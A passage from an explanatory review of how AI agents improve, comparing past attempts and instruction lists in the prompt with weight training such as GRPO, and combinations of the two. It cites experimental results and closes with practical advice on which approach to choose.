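| Past attempts | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Past attempts and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Past attempts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

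Putting past attempts in the prompt added 20.6 points, while GRPO alone added 8.2. Combining them scored highest, but only 2.2 points above past attempts alone. The standard errors of those two means were 1.3 and 1.0 points. Across the five task orders, the differences were −0.6, 2.5, 0.4, 6.7 and 2.3 points, so one order accounted for more than half the total. On AppWorld, adding GRPO lowered the score.

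The results across all four policies make a stronger case for combining them. GRPO raised the mean under every policy, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. It also helped in two other environments, by 6.4 and 4.3 points, though the researchers tried only one task order there. Training on feedback with SDPO raised the mean under two policies and lowered it under the other two.

The small amount of experience probably favoured the prompt. With 32 attempts per task, GRPO had between 672 and 1,408 attempts to learn from in each environment, far fewer than the 24,000 in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison. GRPO alone did about as well as past attempts on the database tasks, which provided the most experience.

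#### Skipped checks

The agent searched less code, read less documentation and looked around fewer rooms because the prompt already contained what it needed from past attempts. But it also skipped checks that depended on the current task. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first.

Adding GRPO brought many of the checks back while the agent continued to save time on familiar searches. In the database environment, trial queries first became rarer, then returned towards their original level. In xarray, the agent more often ran the same test before and after changing the code. In ScienceWorld, it looked more often at a substance it was heating or cooling.

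In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a 119-dollar electricity bill four ways by requesting payment from three roommates. With only past attempts in its prompt, it once requested 31.25 dollars from each and finished. With GRPO training added, in one attempt it calculated $119/4 = 29.75$, read back the three requests and then finished. Over 16 attempts with each setup, adding the training increased successes from 10 to 16 and inspections of the result from 1 to 7. Most of the successes came without an inspection, so checking explains only part of the improvement.

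A plausible reason is that the agent sees a shortcut in past attempts, while GRPO makes the shortcut less likely when it leads to failure. Mirtaheri and colleagues found an association but did not test causation, which would require forcing or preventing the checks. An instruction to inspect the result might restore the checks without training, but they didn't test that either.

#### What this means for an instruction list

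The 20.6-point gain doesn't tell us how much a list of reasoning instructions would help, because the prompts in this study contained raw attempts, not instructions written from critiques, and the tasks required an agent to act in an environment. Raw records had outperformed written lessons in several earlier experiments, so a list might have gained less. A past attempt can also show where a file is or how an interface works, but competition maths problems rarely share such facts.

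Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested the components of some final agents separately. One agent succeeded on 43.8% of the xarray tasks it had already seen when it used both its trained weights and its stored attempts, 32.1% with the weights alone and 23.6% with the attempts alone. On AppWorld, the trained weights alone did worse than the original model. Someone who trains a model alongside a prompt can't assume that either will work well without the other.

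### Learning prompts and weights together

*Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) is an early example of alternating between improving prompts and updating weights. The best strategy used both in seven of nine combinations of task and model, and the gains on GSM8K were 2.5% to 10%. The prompt step did not use written feedback, so these results are not evidence about critiques.

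*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combines written feedback with reinforcement learning. Every six training steps, GEPA revises a set of four or eight prompts, and reinforcement learning then updates the weights while the model uses those prompts. The model's attempts at each question are divided among the prompts, so the rewards also reflect which prompt worked better.

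This method matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the steps on two tasks, predicting the output of code and checking claims against several articles. On maths, reinforcement learning alone needed about 1.4 times as many steps. Fitted curves estimate that this method would level off at 49.2% on maths and 25.0% on checking claims, compared with 46.4% and 17.3% for reinforcement learning alone, but these estimates partly extrapolate beyond the end of training.

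The contributions of the weights and prompts varied by task. On claim checking, the trained weights scored 11.6% with the original prompt, the original weights scored 10.6% with the new prompts, and the two together scored 21.2%. On maths, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, almost entirely because of the trained weights. The maths model was worse at following instructions than the other models, which may have limited the gain from new prompts.

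Using prompts also meant the weights had to change less. At the same score, the model's output probabilities were up to 70% closer to the original model's. That made later training easier. When the task changed from checking claims to predicting code output, 200 steps of reinforcement learning alone gained 2.6 points, while the combined method gained 21.3. Simply distilling the prompted behaviour into the weights levelled off at a lower score than the combined method.

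#### Changing more than the instructions

Instructions are only one part of what surrounds a model. The harness is the code that selects what goes into the prompt, runs tools and determines when to stop. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates between searching for a better harness and training the model on its own successful attempts.

In a search task, changing only the harness matched the result of changing only the weights, with about 6% as many attempts. On AIME problems, the harness alone reached 0.42% accuracy (two correct answers in 480), training alone reached 15.42%, and the two combined reached 24.79%. The small model, Qwen3.5-2B, kept running out of space before it finished its answers. A better harness couldn't prevent this, but training cut the share of unfinished answers from 95.8% to 30.8%.

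A model with a low maths score may know the mathematics but still need to learn a habit, such as finishing on time, that it can't reliably follow from instructions.

Alternating short phases of training and harness search worked better than finishing all the training first, which reached only 15.63% on AIME. When Kim and colleagues restricted the harness search to prompts, the combined method scored 4 to 13 points lower across their three tasks. They picked each method's best point using the test questions, so all these scores are somewhat too high.

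*JoMoHa* (2026) also trains the model that writes the harness. It reports 97.0% from training both models, compared with 89.5% from training only the model that performs the task and 80.5% from training only the harness writer.

Weight updates clearly beat learning in context in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), which studied an agent that meets each situation once and can't retry it. On an adversarial task that tests instruction following, weight updates carried over better to later situations and led to less forgetting. Reusing stored attempts for several updates was critical to learning from so little experience. Together with the results from *WHALE*, this makes it unlikely that either weight updates or learning in context is best for every task.

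### Which to choose

For many teams, the choice depends on whether they can train the model. If the model's owner neither releases the weights nor offers training, they can change only the prompts and the surrounding code.

Otherwise, the number of examples is a good starting point. The experiments used very different amounts:

| Method | Material used |
|---|---|
| Instruction list (Training-Free GRPO) | 100 problems with known answers |
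| Training on critiques and revisions | 1,730 examples |
| GRPO with distilled prompts | 5,000 or 10,000 problems with known answers |
| Training on critiques | 50,000 critiques |

A team with a few dozen critiques should write instructions. Training on critiques and revisions becomes realistic with a few thousand reliable records, especially if a stronger model can write any missing critiques or revisions. These figures are not minimums.

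Instructions are the better choice when someone has to inspect or withdraw a lesson. If the percentage instruction starts to worsen answers about restaurant bills, a developer can read it and switch it off. After training, no single place in the weights corresponds to that instruction. A developer can remove a whole LoRA, but removing one lesson from it generally means retraining without the examples that taught it. Teams that expect to withdraw lessons should keep those examples and the earlier versions of the model.

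Running cost matters more as the number of calls grows. If distilling an instruction list costs $C$ dollars and saves $k$ tokens per call at a price of $p$ dollars per token, it pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{kp}$$

calls. With a training cost of 500 dollars, a list of 6,000 tokens and a price of 1 dollar per million tokens, that is about 83,000 calls. If prompt caching cuts the price to a tenth, it takes 830,000. This assumes that the trained model costs no more to run than the original.

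If a large gain is needed, training may be the better choice. Instructions can add a few points on maths, but most of the gains of 20 points or more in these comparisons came from training. For an agent that works repeatedly in one environment, it makes sense to try putting past attempts in the prompt before using either instructions or training.

A team that can afford training should usually still begin with instructions, because it can reuse the critiques, known answers and held-out questions when it trains. After training, it should compare how the new model performs with the full list of instructions, a shortened list and no list, because the new model may no longer make the mistakes that an instruction was correcting.
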